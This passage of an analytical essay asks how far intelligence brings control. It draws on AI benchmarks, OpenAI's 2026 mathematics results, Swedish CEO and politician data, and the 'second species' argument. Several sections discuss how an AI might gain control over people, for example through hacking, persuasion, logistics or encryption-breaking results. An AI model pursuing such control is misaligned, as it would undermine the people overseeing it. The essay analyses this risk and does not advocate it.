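If a data centre can do the work of 10,000 human-level researchers, doubling A raises that to 20,000. This scale meets all three requirements because it has a human anchor, equal intervals and no obvious ceiling. However, it measures the number of workers rather than their intelligence. Ord points out that such a model describes a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence.

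Ord's equations also show how much the choice of scale matters. If capability A grows at the rate A × log(A), it grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Measuring the same systems by log(A) would show ordinary exponential growth, which looks much less alarming on a chart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index launched in 2025 with roughly forty benchmarks. The method resembles Elo, except that AI models are compared with benchmarks instead of each other. Epoch estimates a capability for every model, and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, rising as the model's capability increases relative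 to the benchmark's difficulty. A hard benchmark can then separate strong models that all get full marks on an easy one.

Epoch fixed the units of its index by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. In September 2026, it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167, the highest score at the time. No person has a score on the index, so a model at 150 isn't equivalent to a person with an IQ of 150, even though the numbers look like IQs.

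The ECI is the most general of these scales, but it covers only what its benchmarks test, and skills that are hard to test automatically count for little. It has no fixed maximum, but in practice it stops separating models when they all get nearly full marks on the hardest benchmark. It therefore depends on people continuing to write harder benchmarks, for which they must know the correct answers or at least be able to recognise them.

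### Counting theorems

Unsolved mathematics avoids part of that problem, because a computer can check a proof that nobody had thought of. In *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, TruePath's measure is the rate of proving new theorems, weighted by their importance. The measure was hypothetical around 2023, but by late 2026 AI models were settling enough open problems to make it partly testable.

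The best-controlled test so far is *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems associated with Paul Erdős. From 652 that were still open, he chose those he thought hardest and most interesting, which gave 68 conjectures. He required that a human solution to each problem merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no human help and no internet connection. They had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

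A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved five in all, including a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, so about eleven times as much money was spent for two and a half times as many resolved problems. Some of that money was spent solving the same problems again.

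The benchmark has some obvious defects as a measuring instrument. Four models scored zero, so their scores don't show which is the most capable. Requiring Lean may also understate ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. And the score depends on prices. Astra disproved the 1931 conjecture during the main run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count the result because it cost $405, which was over budget. If OpenAI had charged half as much, the same work would have raised the score from two to three.

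The 68 conjectures also lack a human anchor. Mathematicians had failed to settle any of them, so the human score started at zero by construction, which makes the comparison unfair. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, comes closer by using problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In its second round, four AI systems between them earned at least one passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. The mathematicians who solved these problems could in principle report how long they took, but such problems are scarce and may soon be too easy for AI systems.

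Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions from anyone, on any budget, and many came from a single OpenAI release.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family settles about one problem, the model settled about 9% of the problems, before any corrections. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish.

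The results have been verified unevenly. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the first three withdrawals to a wrong sign in one manuscript, on which the other two depended. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether those problems were harder than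 the ones it solved or just different.

A Lean certificate shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement matches the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof and the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. FrontierMath Erdős guards against such mismatches by fixing the Lean statement before a model begins.

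There is also a dispute about how much of the Navier–Stokes work was the model's own. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, the result is weaker evidence about the model's intelligence, even if the proof is correct.

On 26 October OpenAI announced more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. Three leading researchers in the field agreed to examine it but said nobody should treat their involvement as certification.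 In early November they had not yet given their verdict. Anthropic has also announced a disproof, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists studies it, so for now the claim shouldn't count towards any score.

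### Who sets the weights

Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier AI system by Tsoukalas and colleagues that resolved 9 of 353 formal statements based on Erdős problems, or 2.5%. Astra resolved 2 of 68, or 2.9%. The rates are similar, but Tsoukalas and colleagues used whatever statements volunteers had already written in Lean, while Bloom picked the problems he considered hardest and most interesting. Weighting problems by importance is supposed to capture this difference, but it requires someone to choose the weights.

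Bloom selected the problems for FrontierMath Erdős, and he calls his selection "very personal and subjective" and notes that it favours his own topics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another set of open problems, whose tiers of significance rest on the opinions of mathematicians, mainly an editorial board. OpenAI judged its own model's results, which is the least satisfactory arrangement because the company has an interest in the answer.

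Even counting the results takes judgement, because a proof that settles several conjectures could count as one result or several. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A proof of any one of them would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could settle 3 of the 68. OpenAI says that its October proof of one conjecture about waves also settles two others.

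Many mathematicians would object to weighting solved problems at all. In *Slopocalypse*, a blog post about the 722 manuscripts, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit calls solving such problems a proxy for "what is really important (new understanding)". The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao argued in an October lecture that problem-solving is only a means to broader ends. Adamczewski and Bloom add that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them, which is often the harder part of research.

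This criticism is fair if theorem counts are meant to measure mathematical progress, but it is less damaging if they are meant to measure reasoning, because a proof that teaches nobody anything may still have been very hard to find. The weights would then have to reflect difficulty, and the best available guide to difficulty is how long capable people have tried and failed. However, many old problems remain unsolved only because few people have worked on them, and even a famous one may be solved by a small change to a known method.

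The number of problems a model solves per day depends on computing hardware as well as intelligence. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from 21 September, says that a model whose training began on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 open problems. That is over four a day, but twice as many copies of the model working on different problems might have resolved eight. A rate per dollar, as in FrontierMath Erdős, is a better measure, provided that the price of computing doesn't change.

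### What theorems say about control

One advantage of measuring intelligence by mathematical output is that the output depends very little on how much control a system has. Astra worked on the Erdős problems without allies, legal authority or an internet connection. Counting theorems therefore avoids the circularity of Patel's first definition.

A model that proves more theorems would not necessarily gain more control from the same starting position. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) notes that the disproof will not speed up computers. A result can overturn the starting point of hundreds of papers without giving anyone a new practical ability. A less celebrated theorem that broke a common encryption method would be far more useful to an agent that wanted control. (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in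 August, covers lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods, among other subjects.) Weighting theorems by their practical consequences would bring control back into the measure of intelligence.

The release of these results also shows who controlled them. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by an advisory group of mathematicians, asked AI companies on 29 September to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts a week later. The company chose the problems, when to publish and what to leave out, so most of the influence the manuscripts have had over mathematicians belongs to OpenAI, not the model.

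### One factor or several

Any single scale assumes that ability is roughly one quantity. This assumption has some basis in people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI by treating each model as a test-taker. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a single component accounted for around 80% of the variation between language models on a group of standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that one number can predict much of a model's performance, at least on tests like those.

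Other studies have found more than one dimension of capability. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors, which were reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), found a strong general component and a second that separated models good at working through tasks with tools from models good at mathematics and vision. All these studies are older than the models that produced the 2026 proofs.

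A general factor across models could also arise because AI companies give their newer models more computing power and better training in many skills at once. The skills would then improve together even if they were unrelated inside the model. Similarly, rich schools may have better science results, orchestras and football teams than poor ones, so a statistician could extract a strong general factor from a table of schools. It wouldn't follow that science and football use the same ability, or that hiring a physics teacher would help the football team. If a company trained a model especially hard on mathematics, its mathematics might likewise improve without its judgement of people improving.

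The manuscripts themselves suggest an uneven profile. The model apparently settled questions that had defeated specialists for decades, yet Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of its papers as AI slop, and another mathematician couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Explaining an argument to a colleague is also an intellectual skill, and many graduate students are better at it. (OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data, so it may not have tried very hard to make them readable.)

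Unevenness matters because control may depend on a combination of skills, which an average doesn't show. For example, a plan might require three steps to succeed: hacking, persuasion and logistics. One AI system has a 99% chance at two of the steps and a 5% chance at the third. Another has a 68% chance at each. Their average chances are almost the same, but the first system completes the plan about 5% of the time and the second about 31%. If success at any one step were enough, the first system would do better, succeeding more than 99.9% of the time compared with about 97% for the second.

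## What differences among people show

IQ tests can compare people, though they can't rank a superhuman machine. People are also the only agents whose intelligence and later success researchers have recorded in very large numbers. Researchers can't observe control directly, so they use imperfect proxies such as income, occupation and public office. For example, a banker may earn more than a member of parliament but have much less say in what happens to the country.

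Much of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where the army examined almost every man at age 18 while military service was compulsory. Recruits took a test of inductive reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and scored what economists call non-cognitive ability, which included willingness to take responsibility, persistence, emotional stability and an outgoing character. Researchers have matched the results with tax and company records from decades later. Because the men took the tests before their careers began, successful careers can't have raised their scores.

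### Politicians, doctors and chief executives

Dal Bó and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked such scores to records of Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators. They found that politicians were on average significantly smarter than the people they represented. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, use figures from the same study to argue that intelligence matters less for leadership than for other skilled work. The scores are in standard deviations above the average man:

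| Occupation | Cognitive score | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Political scientists | +0.9 | 513,000 |

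Every group of leaders earns more than every group of professionals but has lower intelligence scores. Barak and Edelman infer that extra intelligence is worth less in setting long-term goals than in work such as engineering, partly because the future is hard to predict. They expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

Among leaders, however, scores rise with the size of the job. CEOs of companies with at least 250 employees score almost half a standard deviation higher than CEOs of companies with 10 to 24, and members of parliament score slightly higher than mayors. You would expect this if intelligence helped people gain control. The comparison with doctors is less informative, because medical schools choose students largely by academic results and voters don't choose mayors that way. An occupation's average score reflects whom it attracts and admits, so we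 can't use it to work out how much more a mayor would achieve with another 15 IQ points.

### Intelligence compared with height

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. They had the army's measurements of height as well as its two ability scores. In standard deviations above the average man, the group averages work out as follows:

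| Group | Number of men | Cognitive | Non-cognitive | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs, assets under 100 million kronor | 21,937 | +0.45 | +0.60 | +0.18 |
| CEOs, 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | +0.75 | +0.91 | +0.35 |
| CEOs, 1 to 10 billion | 672 | +0.88 | +1.06 | +0.38 |
| CEOs, over 10 billion | 148 | +1.04 | +1.30 | +0.67 |
| Doctors | 9,384 | +1.21 | +0.74 | +0.29 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | +1.02 | +0.46 | +0.21 |
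| Lawyers | 6,192 | +0.78 | +0.60 | +0.24 |
| Finance professionals | 8,823 | +0.61 | +0.64 | +0.24 |

The CEOs of the very largest companies score about as high as engineers, well above lawyers and not far below doctors, so the gap that Barak and Edelman point to shrinks considerably as companies get bigger. The CEOs stand out most for their non-cognitive ability.

Among these men, at least, becoming a CEO was more closely related to intelligence than to height, although Patel suggested that extreme power might be more closely related to height than to abstract reasoning. When Adams and colleagues used the three traits to predict which men would become CEOs, non-cognitive ability got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. By their calculation, one centimetre of height counts as much as 0.91 IQ points, so a man 10 centimetres taller than another has about the same advantage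 as one with 9 more IQ points.

This is an exchange rate of the kind TruePath asked for, but it applies only to small differences. If it held for differences of any size, an AI with a lead of 200 IQ points would have the same advantage as a man 2.2 metres taller than his rivals. Nobody would trust an extrapolation that far for height, and it is no more reliable for IQ.

The three traits leave most of a CEO's success unexplained. The median CEO among the largest companies has a higher cognitive score than 83% of men and a better combination of all three traits than 95%. More than 60,000 men in the data had a better combination, but only 0.1% of the population earned more. These CEOs earned about 12 times as much as the general population. After adjusting for the three traits, Adams and colleagues still found that they earned 9.7 times as much. They describe the traits as apparently "necessary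 but not sufficient" for reaching the top. "Necessary" is a little strong for intelligence alone, since roughly one in twenty of these CEOs had a below-average cognitive score.

Among male CEOs with the same height and non-cognitive scores, one whose cognitive score is one standard deviation higher earns about 13% more. If their companies are also the same size, he earns only about 7% more. Much of the benefit of intelligence therefore comes from getting to run a larger company. The 7% is closer to the effect of intelligence alone, because the 13% includes some of the benefit of the position that intelligence helped him win. The same distinction came up in the example of the company that gave its better AI model a budget and access to every department.

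A constant percentage also means more money at higher pay. For a CEO earning 750,000 kronor a year, 13% is about 100,000 kronor, and for one earning 6.2 million it is about 800,000. Adams and colleagues call the relation between traits and pay close to linear, but they measure pay on a logarithmic scale, so in kronor the curve gets steeper. We can't tell from the pay records whether control also rises more steeply, because that depends on whether a second million kronor brings as much control as the first.

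Intelligence at 18 was a better guide to which men would run large companies than to what they would do there. Adams and colleagues studied 1,683 CEOs who had run at least two companies. They tested whether intelligence and two other traits were related to six measures, including debt, acquisitions and operating performance. Only 3 of the 18 relations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. More intelligent CEOs tended to take on more debt and buy more companies, but had slightly worse operating results. Adams and colleagues suspect this is because struggling companies look for better CEOs.

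### Income and leadership more generally

Sweden's CEOs are an unusual group, so broader samples are a useful comparison. *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (Strenze, 2007) combined the results of studies that measured people's intelligence and followed them over time. Intelligence had a correlation of 0.56 with later education, 0.43 with occupation and 0.20 with income. Strenze concluded that intelligence was a powerful predictor of success, but not overwhelmingly better than school grades or parents' social position. Of the three outcomes, income comes closest to resources an agent could use to get its way, and it had the weakest correlation with intelligence.

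Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and Leadership*, did the same for leadership, using 151 samples. They found a correlation of 0.21, which rose to 0.27 after they corrected for range restriction, the distortion that arises when a sample covers only part of the range researchers want to know about. For example, in Adams and colleagues' data, the cognitive scores of the CEOs of the largest companies are only 63% as spread out as those of all men, because few men with low scores become CEOs of such companies. If intelligence and some measure of success had a correlation of 0.50 among all men, the correlation would fall to about 0.34 in a group with 63% of the spread in intelligence, even though each IQ point still brought the same benefit.

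Selection can hide the benefit in another way. A CEO of modest intelligence probably had something else in his favour, such as charm, family money or luck. Less intelligent CEOs therefore tend to have more of these other advantages, which makes intelligence look less useful among CEOs than it was for everyone who tried to become one.

Grace argues from everyday observations that intelligence is not a large factor in success. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn "very roughly" $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, or about $200 to $620 per point. Elected representatives are on average only slightly smarter than other people. Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on intelligence tests, "isn't a major force in the world".

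The earnings figures are the best of this evidence. Wealth is closer to control than a salary is, and Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?*, found that it is more weakly related to IQ than earnings are. After allowing for other differences between people, he could detect no relation between Americans' IQ scores and their wealth. This strengthens the case against the steep view. The remark about Mensa is weaker evidence because Mensa is a social club, which people join to meet one another. A prime minister who could pass its test has no particular reason to take it.

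Grace also notices that many people who become very successful through their cognitive skills do so by displaying them. Comedians, actors and songwriters can become extremely rich and famous, while scientists and engineers, who use their intelligence to make decisions about the world, do so less often. Judge and colleagues' results partly fit this, since leadership was more strongly related to how intelligent people seemed than to how well they did on written tests. But Grace allows that the difference may just reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners. For example, a song, unlike a bridge, can reach a hundred million people at almost no extra cost.

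### The supposed plateau

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Brown, Wai and Chabris found no threshold above which higher intelligence scores stopped helping, although some people believe there is one at an IQ of about 120. They used four studies that had followed a total of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, and compared straight lines with curves for the relation between scores and outcomes in work, education, health and social life. Most relations were either close to a straight line or too weak to matter. Samples of this kind provide little evidence about the extreme top, however, because only about 65 of 48,558 ordinary people would have an IQ above 145.

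*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the Swedish army's cognitive scores for 59,000 men. According to the paper's summary, quoted in a Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title (2023), average ability rises strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levels off at about one standard deviation above average. Men in the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, adds that differences in prestige between doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive abilities.

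According to Fortune (2023), the researchers concluded that they had no evidence that people with extraordinary wages were more deserving than people who earned half as much. This seems a fair reading of their data if "deserving" means more intelligent. But Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how intelligent people are at each level of pay, not how much they earn at each level of intelligence. The two curves can look very different, so the plateau doesn't show that the returns to intelligence flatten.

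Suppose everyone earns €40,000 a year, plus €500 for each IQ point above 100 or minus €500 for each point below. Every year, a lottery also gives €200,000 to 1% of the population. The winners become the top 1% of earners, and because they were chosen at random, their average IQ is 100. The people just below them are the most intelligent of those who didn't win. A plot of average IQ against income would rise steadily and then drop sharply at the top, even though each IQ point adds €500 to everyone's income.

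In its account of the study, the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck and the social environment a person was born into probably play a major role at the top. It also notes that the study covered only the cognitive skills of men in Sweden.

The mix of occupations can have a similar effect. In Adams and colleagues' data, engineers earned an average of 572,000 kronor and had an average cognitive score of +1.02, doctors earned 834,000 and scored +1.21, and finance professionals earned 1,071,000 and scored +0.61. Finance professionals thus earned more than doctors, though their average score was more than half a standard deviation lower. That could happen even if the most intelligent people in finance earned the most within that field. The mix of occupations may help explain why the relation stays close to a straight line among CEOs but not, according to Keuschnigg and colleagues,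 among top earners as a whole.

Researchers disagree about whether there is a plateau. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply to Keuschnigg and colleagues, reports that the relation between average ability and average earnings gets steeper near the top. This holds for both earnings at a given ability and ability at given earnings, so the choice between the two analyses can't explain the disagreement.

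### Why the most powerful people needn't be the most intelligent

The observation that the powerful are seldom geniuses is less damaging to the steep view than it seems. If intelligence and success both follow normal curves and have a correlation of *r*, then people whose success is *s* standard deviations above average have an expected intelligence of

E(intelligence) = r × s.

The most successful person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in success. If intelligence and success have a correlation of 0.25, which lies between the estimates for income and leadership, that person's expected intelligence is 0.25 × 4.75, or only about 1.2 standard deviations above average, an IQ of 118. The example with ten invented traits in the discussion of Patel's essay gave a similar result, but the correlation here comes from real people.

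The CEO data allow a rough check of whether intelligence matters less at the top than lower down. The 148 heads of the largest companies were about one in 8,600 of the men studied. If they were the most successful 148 on a single normal scale, their average success would be 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Their average intelligence was 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, which implies a correlation of 1.04 ÷ 3.9, or about 0.27. The same calculation for all 26,000 CEOs, treated as the most successful 2%, gives about 0.21. Both figures are crude because running a company is not the only way to succeed, but they don't suggest that intelligence matters less at the top.

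A correlation of 0.25 can still make a large difference to someone's chances. Under the same assumptions, a person with an IQ of 130 is about 12 times as likely as someone with an IQ of 100 to reach the one-in-a-million level, and a person with an IQ of 145 is about 39 times as likely. Even at an IQ of 145, though, the chance is only about 18 in a million. A country of ten million people would have some 13,500 people with an IQ above 145 but only ten people at the one-in-a-million level, so nearly all of the high-IQ group would fall short of it.

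This answers the argument that intelligence can't matter much because Mensa doesn't run the world. It doesn't show that intelligence brings a lot of control, because a correlation of 0.3 could go with a small or a large difference in income, as in the two towns.

In two hypothetical countries, intelligence has a correlation of 0.25 with success, and the most powerful person in a million has an expected IQ of 118. Each standard deviation of success brings 10% more control in the first country and ten times as much control in the second. Someone one standard deviation more intelligent than a neighbour will typically have about 2% more control in the first country and 78% more in the second. If the relation continued in a straight line, a lead of ten standard deviations would bring 27% more control in the first country and 316 times as much in the second. We therefore can't use the IQs of presidents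 and CEOs to determine which country is more like our own.

### Heavy tails

Some people who expect steep returns point out that achievement is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. Some scientists publish far more than ten times as many important papers as the average scientist, while no adult is ten times as tall as the average person. Differences in wealth are larger still. If small differences in ability produce such large differences in achievement, a machine with a much larger advantage in ability might achieve an enormous amount.

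In 1957, the physicist William Shockley suggested that publishing a paper requires several different abilities, such as finding a good problem, working on it effectively, recognising a result and writing it up. If output is proportional to the product of eight such factors, a researcher who is 50% better at each will be about 25 times as productive (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). An advantage of 1% in each would increase output by about 8%.

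However, the advantages multiply this way only if they extend to all the factors. A researcher who is 50% better at one factor and average at the rest is 50% more productive, not 25 times as productive. An AI that was brilliant at proofs but mediocre at choosing problems would get the smaller benefit. Gaining control may also depend on factors that intelligence doesn't improve much, such as holding a valid passport or having long-standing personal ties to a government minister.

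Heavy tails can also arise without any differences in ability. Lottery winners have extreme incomes, but they were no more able than anyone else. More realistically, a singer with one hit gets better songwriters, more publicity and a larger audience for the next record. Keuschnigg and colleagues started from theories in which an early advantage keeps producing further advantages like these. The steep view therefore requires evidence that the most able people achieve disproportionately more.

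The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed Americans who did extremely well on reasoning tests by the age of 13, found that those in the top 1 in 10,000 achieved more than those in the top 1 in 100. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence stops helping above an IQ of 120. But the study has mostly counted accomplishments such as doctorates, publications and patents, which are better evidence of what intelligence does for science than of whether it would let someone prevail over people who wanted to stop them.

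### Families and ambitions

Intelligent people also tend to have had other advantages, which could make intelligence look more useful than it is. For example, well-connected parents might get their sons both a good education and a good job. One way to test this is to compare brothers, who grew up with the same parents and much the same money. Adams and colleagues found that among men with the same kind of education across the whole Swedish population, one standard deviation more cognitive ability went with about 6% more income. When they compared brothers, it went with about 7% more. Dal Bó and colleagues likewise found that politicians were unusually able even after allowing for family background. The advantages that brothers share therefore don't seem to account for the relation between ability and success.

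Family still matters a great deal to who ends up in charge. Heirs who ran their family's company had cognitive scores 0.30 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.59 for CEOs of companies that no family controlled. The heirs' companies were also much smaller. The heirs got control through their families, and a more intelligent outsider could not have competed for it on equal terms.

Adjusting for background can also go too far. Among CEOs with the same education, height, non-cognitive ability and company size, those with a cognitive score one standard deviation higher earn only about 3% more. But intelligence may have helped a CEO get into a better university and then a larger company. Adjusting for education and company size removes those benefits from the estimate, which then misses most of the effect of intelligence on pay.

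People's aims can lower the estimate, because many intelligent people don't want control. A mathematician who would hate running a company counts in the statistics as someone whose intelligence didn't lead to running one. Adams and colleagues looked at the occupations of men with better traits than the median head of one of the largest companies. Of the roughly 54,000 whose occupation they knew, about a third were in corporate management. Many of the others were in computing, engineering, teaching or medicine, and about a tenth were in low-skilled jobs.

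Lack of ambition can't be the whole explanation. The third who worked in management numbered 18,000 men, more than 100 for each CEO of a very large company. They had already chosen the career that leads to the top, and Adams and colleagues doubt that so many of them would have turned the top job down. For an AI trying to gain control, the most relevant comparison would be between people who tried equally hard, but none of these studies measured effort.

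### How far beyond people the evidence reaches

Many people accept all of these findings but think they have little bearing on superintelligence. In their view, human brains are so similar that even the difference between a genius and an ordinary person is tiny compared with what is possible. Luck, charm and family then decide most contests between people, just as a slight breeze can decide a race between equally fast runners. On this view, those advantages wouldn't help anyone against a superintelligence, any more than the breeze would help a runner beat a motorcycle.

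Grace replies that the human range is often wide. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while amateur and random play are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points apart (an estimate based on guesses from an online forum). Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach world champion level until 1997. If the human range were a tiny part of the scale, computers should have crossed it much faster.

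The reply rebuts the claim that all people are nearly identical in ability, but it is weaker as a defence of extrapolation. Grace compares the human range with the space below it, from random moves up to amateur play, while the risk arguments concern the space above it. Chess programs kept improving after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Much of the range among human players also comes from training. A grandmaster has usually studied the game for many thousands of hours and a beginner hasn't, so their general intelligence may differ much less than their chess ability.

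One weakness of the comparison between runners and a motorcycle is that it assumes intelligence matters for gaining control the way speed matters in a race. A much faster competitor wins a race because only speed counts. If the judges gave the prize to the runner they liked best, a motorcycle would help little. The human data can't rule out that gaining control is more like this second contest, because a trait that matters little over a small range may also matter little over a large one.

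If each standard deviation of intelligence continued to bring Swedish CEOs 13% more pay, a CEO who was ten standard deviations more intelligent than his colleagues would earn about three and a half times as much as they did. One reader might take this as a sign that even an extraordinary mind would be an ordinary business rival. Another might think it absurd that such a person would work for a salary at all, and conclude that the pattern must stop holding somewhere. The data can't be used to choose between these readings, because none of the 26,000 CEOs was anywhere near that intelligent.

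## Individual intelligence compared with numbers and culture

None of the Swedish CEOs was far enough ahead of his rivals to show what a very large lead in intelligence does. Humans do have a very large lead over other animals, and many risk arguments, like Bostrom's about the gorillas, start from that comparison. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) calls this the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth if AI systems that didn't want to obey people became better than them at coordinating and using technology.

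The full argument has four steps. Humans control other species. Humans are more intelligent than other species. Their intelligence explains their control. Therefore, something more intelligent than humans would control humans.

Few people dispute that humans have a great deal of control over other large animals. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60% of the world's mammals by weight, humans 36% and wild mammals 4%. Human control over smaller creatures is less consistent. People have eradicated smallpox but not rats or malaria mosquitoes, despite a lot of effort.

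Grace points out that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them, and have no obviously greater control over their environment. This is a weak test, because an elephant has little to gain from ruling gnats, but intelligence and control don't rise together across the animal kingdom in general. The argument that intelligence brings control rests on one species, humans, who also have unusually skilful hands, language and a population of eight billion, so you can't tell from this case alone which of these differences mattered.

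### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace's main objection is that individual intelligence doesn't explain human control. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but mostly that of Alice and the many people who lived between them, who shared and saved up their discoveries. Bob can also coordinate with others more easily, using banks and instant messaging, while Alice's tribe might occasionally meet other tribes to trade.

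On this view, human-level intelligence achieves very little by itself. Grace describes what it produces as a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes. An AI system as intelligent as a person would need what a modern person gets from society. Grace guesses that it could be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. But some knowledge exists only in customs or in the design of a factory, and people might refuse to employ the system, grant it legal rights or listen to it.

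The story of Alice and Bob mainly tests the effect of living in a different society. It shows that ten thousand years of accumulated culture outweigh the difference between a genius and an average person, but not how much intelligence matters among people who share a culture. The earnings data are better evidence on that question.

Grace's other example is the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people worked for several years to build the first atomic bombs. John von Neumann, an exceptionally brilliant mathematician, joined the project, but it still took years. Grace infers that an AI somewhat more intelligent than a person might make substantial progress on one research project, but wouldn't produce better weapons than a whole society could. In her view, anyone who expects it to is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Similarly, someone twice as intelligent as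 everyone else could buy more of the technology that everyone else uses, but wouldn't have technology twice as good.

A hundred thousand overstates the number of researchers. Most of those people built and ran plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium, and only a few thousand worked at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs. But this makes it look even harder for intelligence to replace large numbers of people, since von Neumann's insights couldn't replace the labor of building and running the plants.

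Grace allows an exception for work that depends on the best individual. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Society as a whole can't either, so the first AI that does has overtaken all of society while being only slightly better than the best person. Astra's disproof of a conjecture open since 1931 may be an example.

### Geniuses and butterflies

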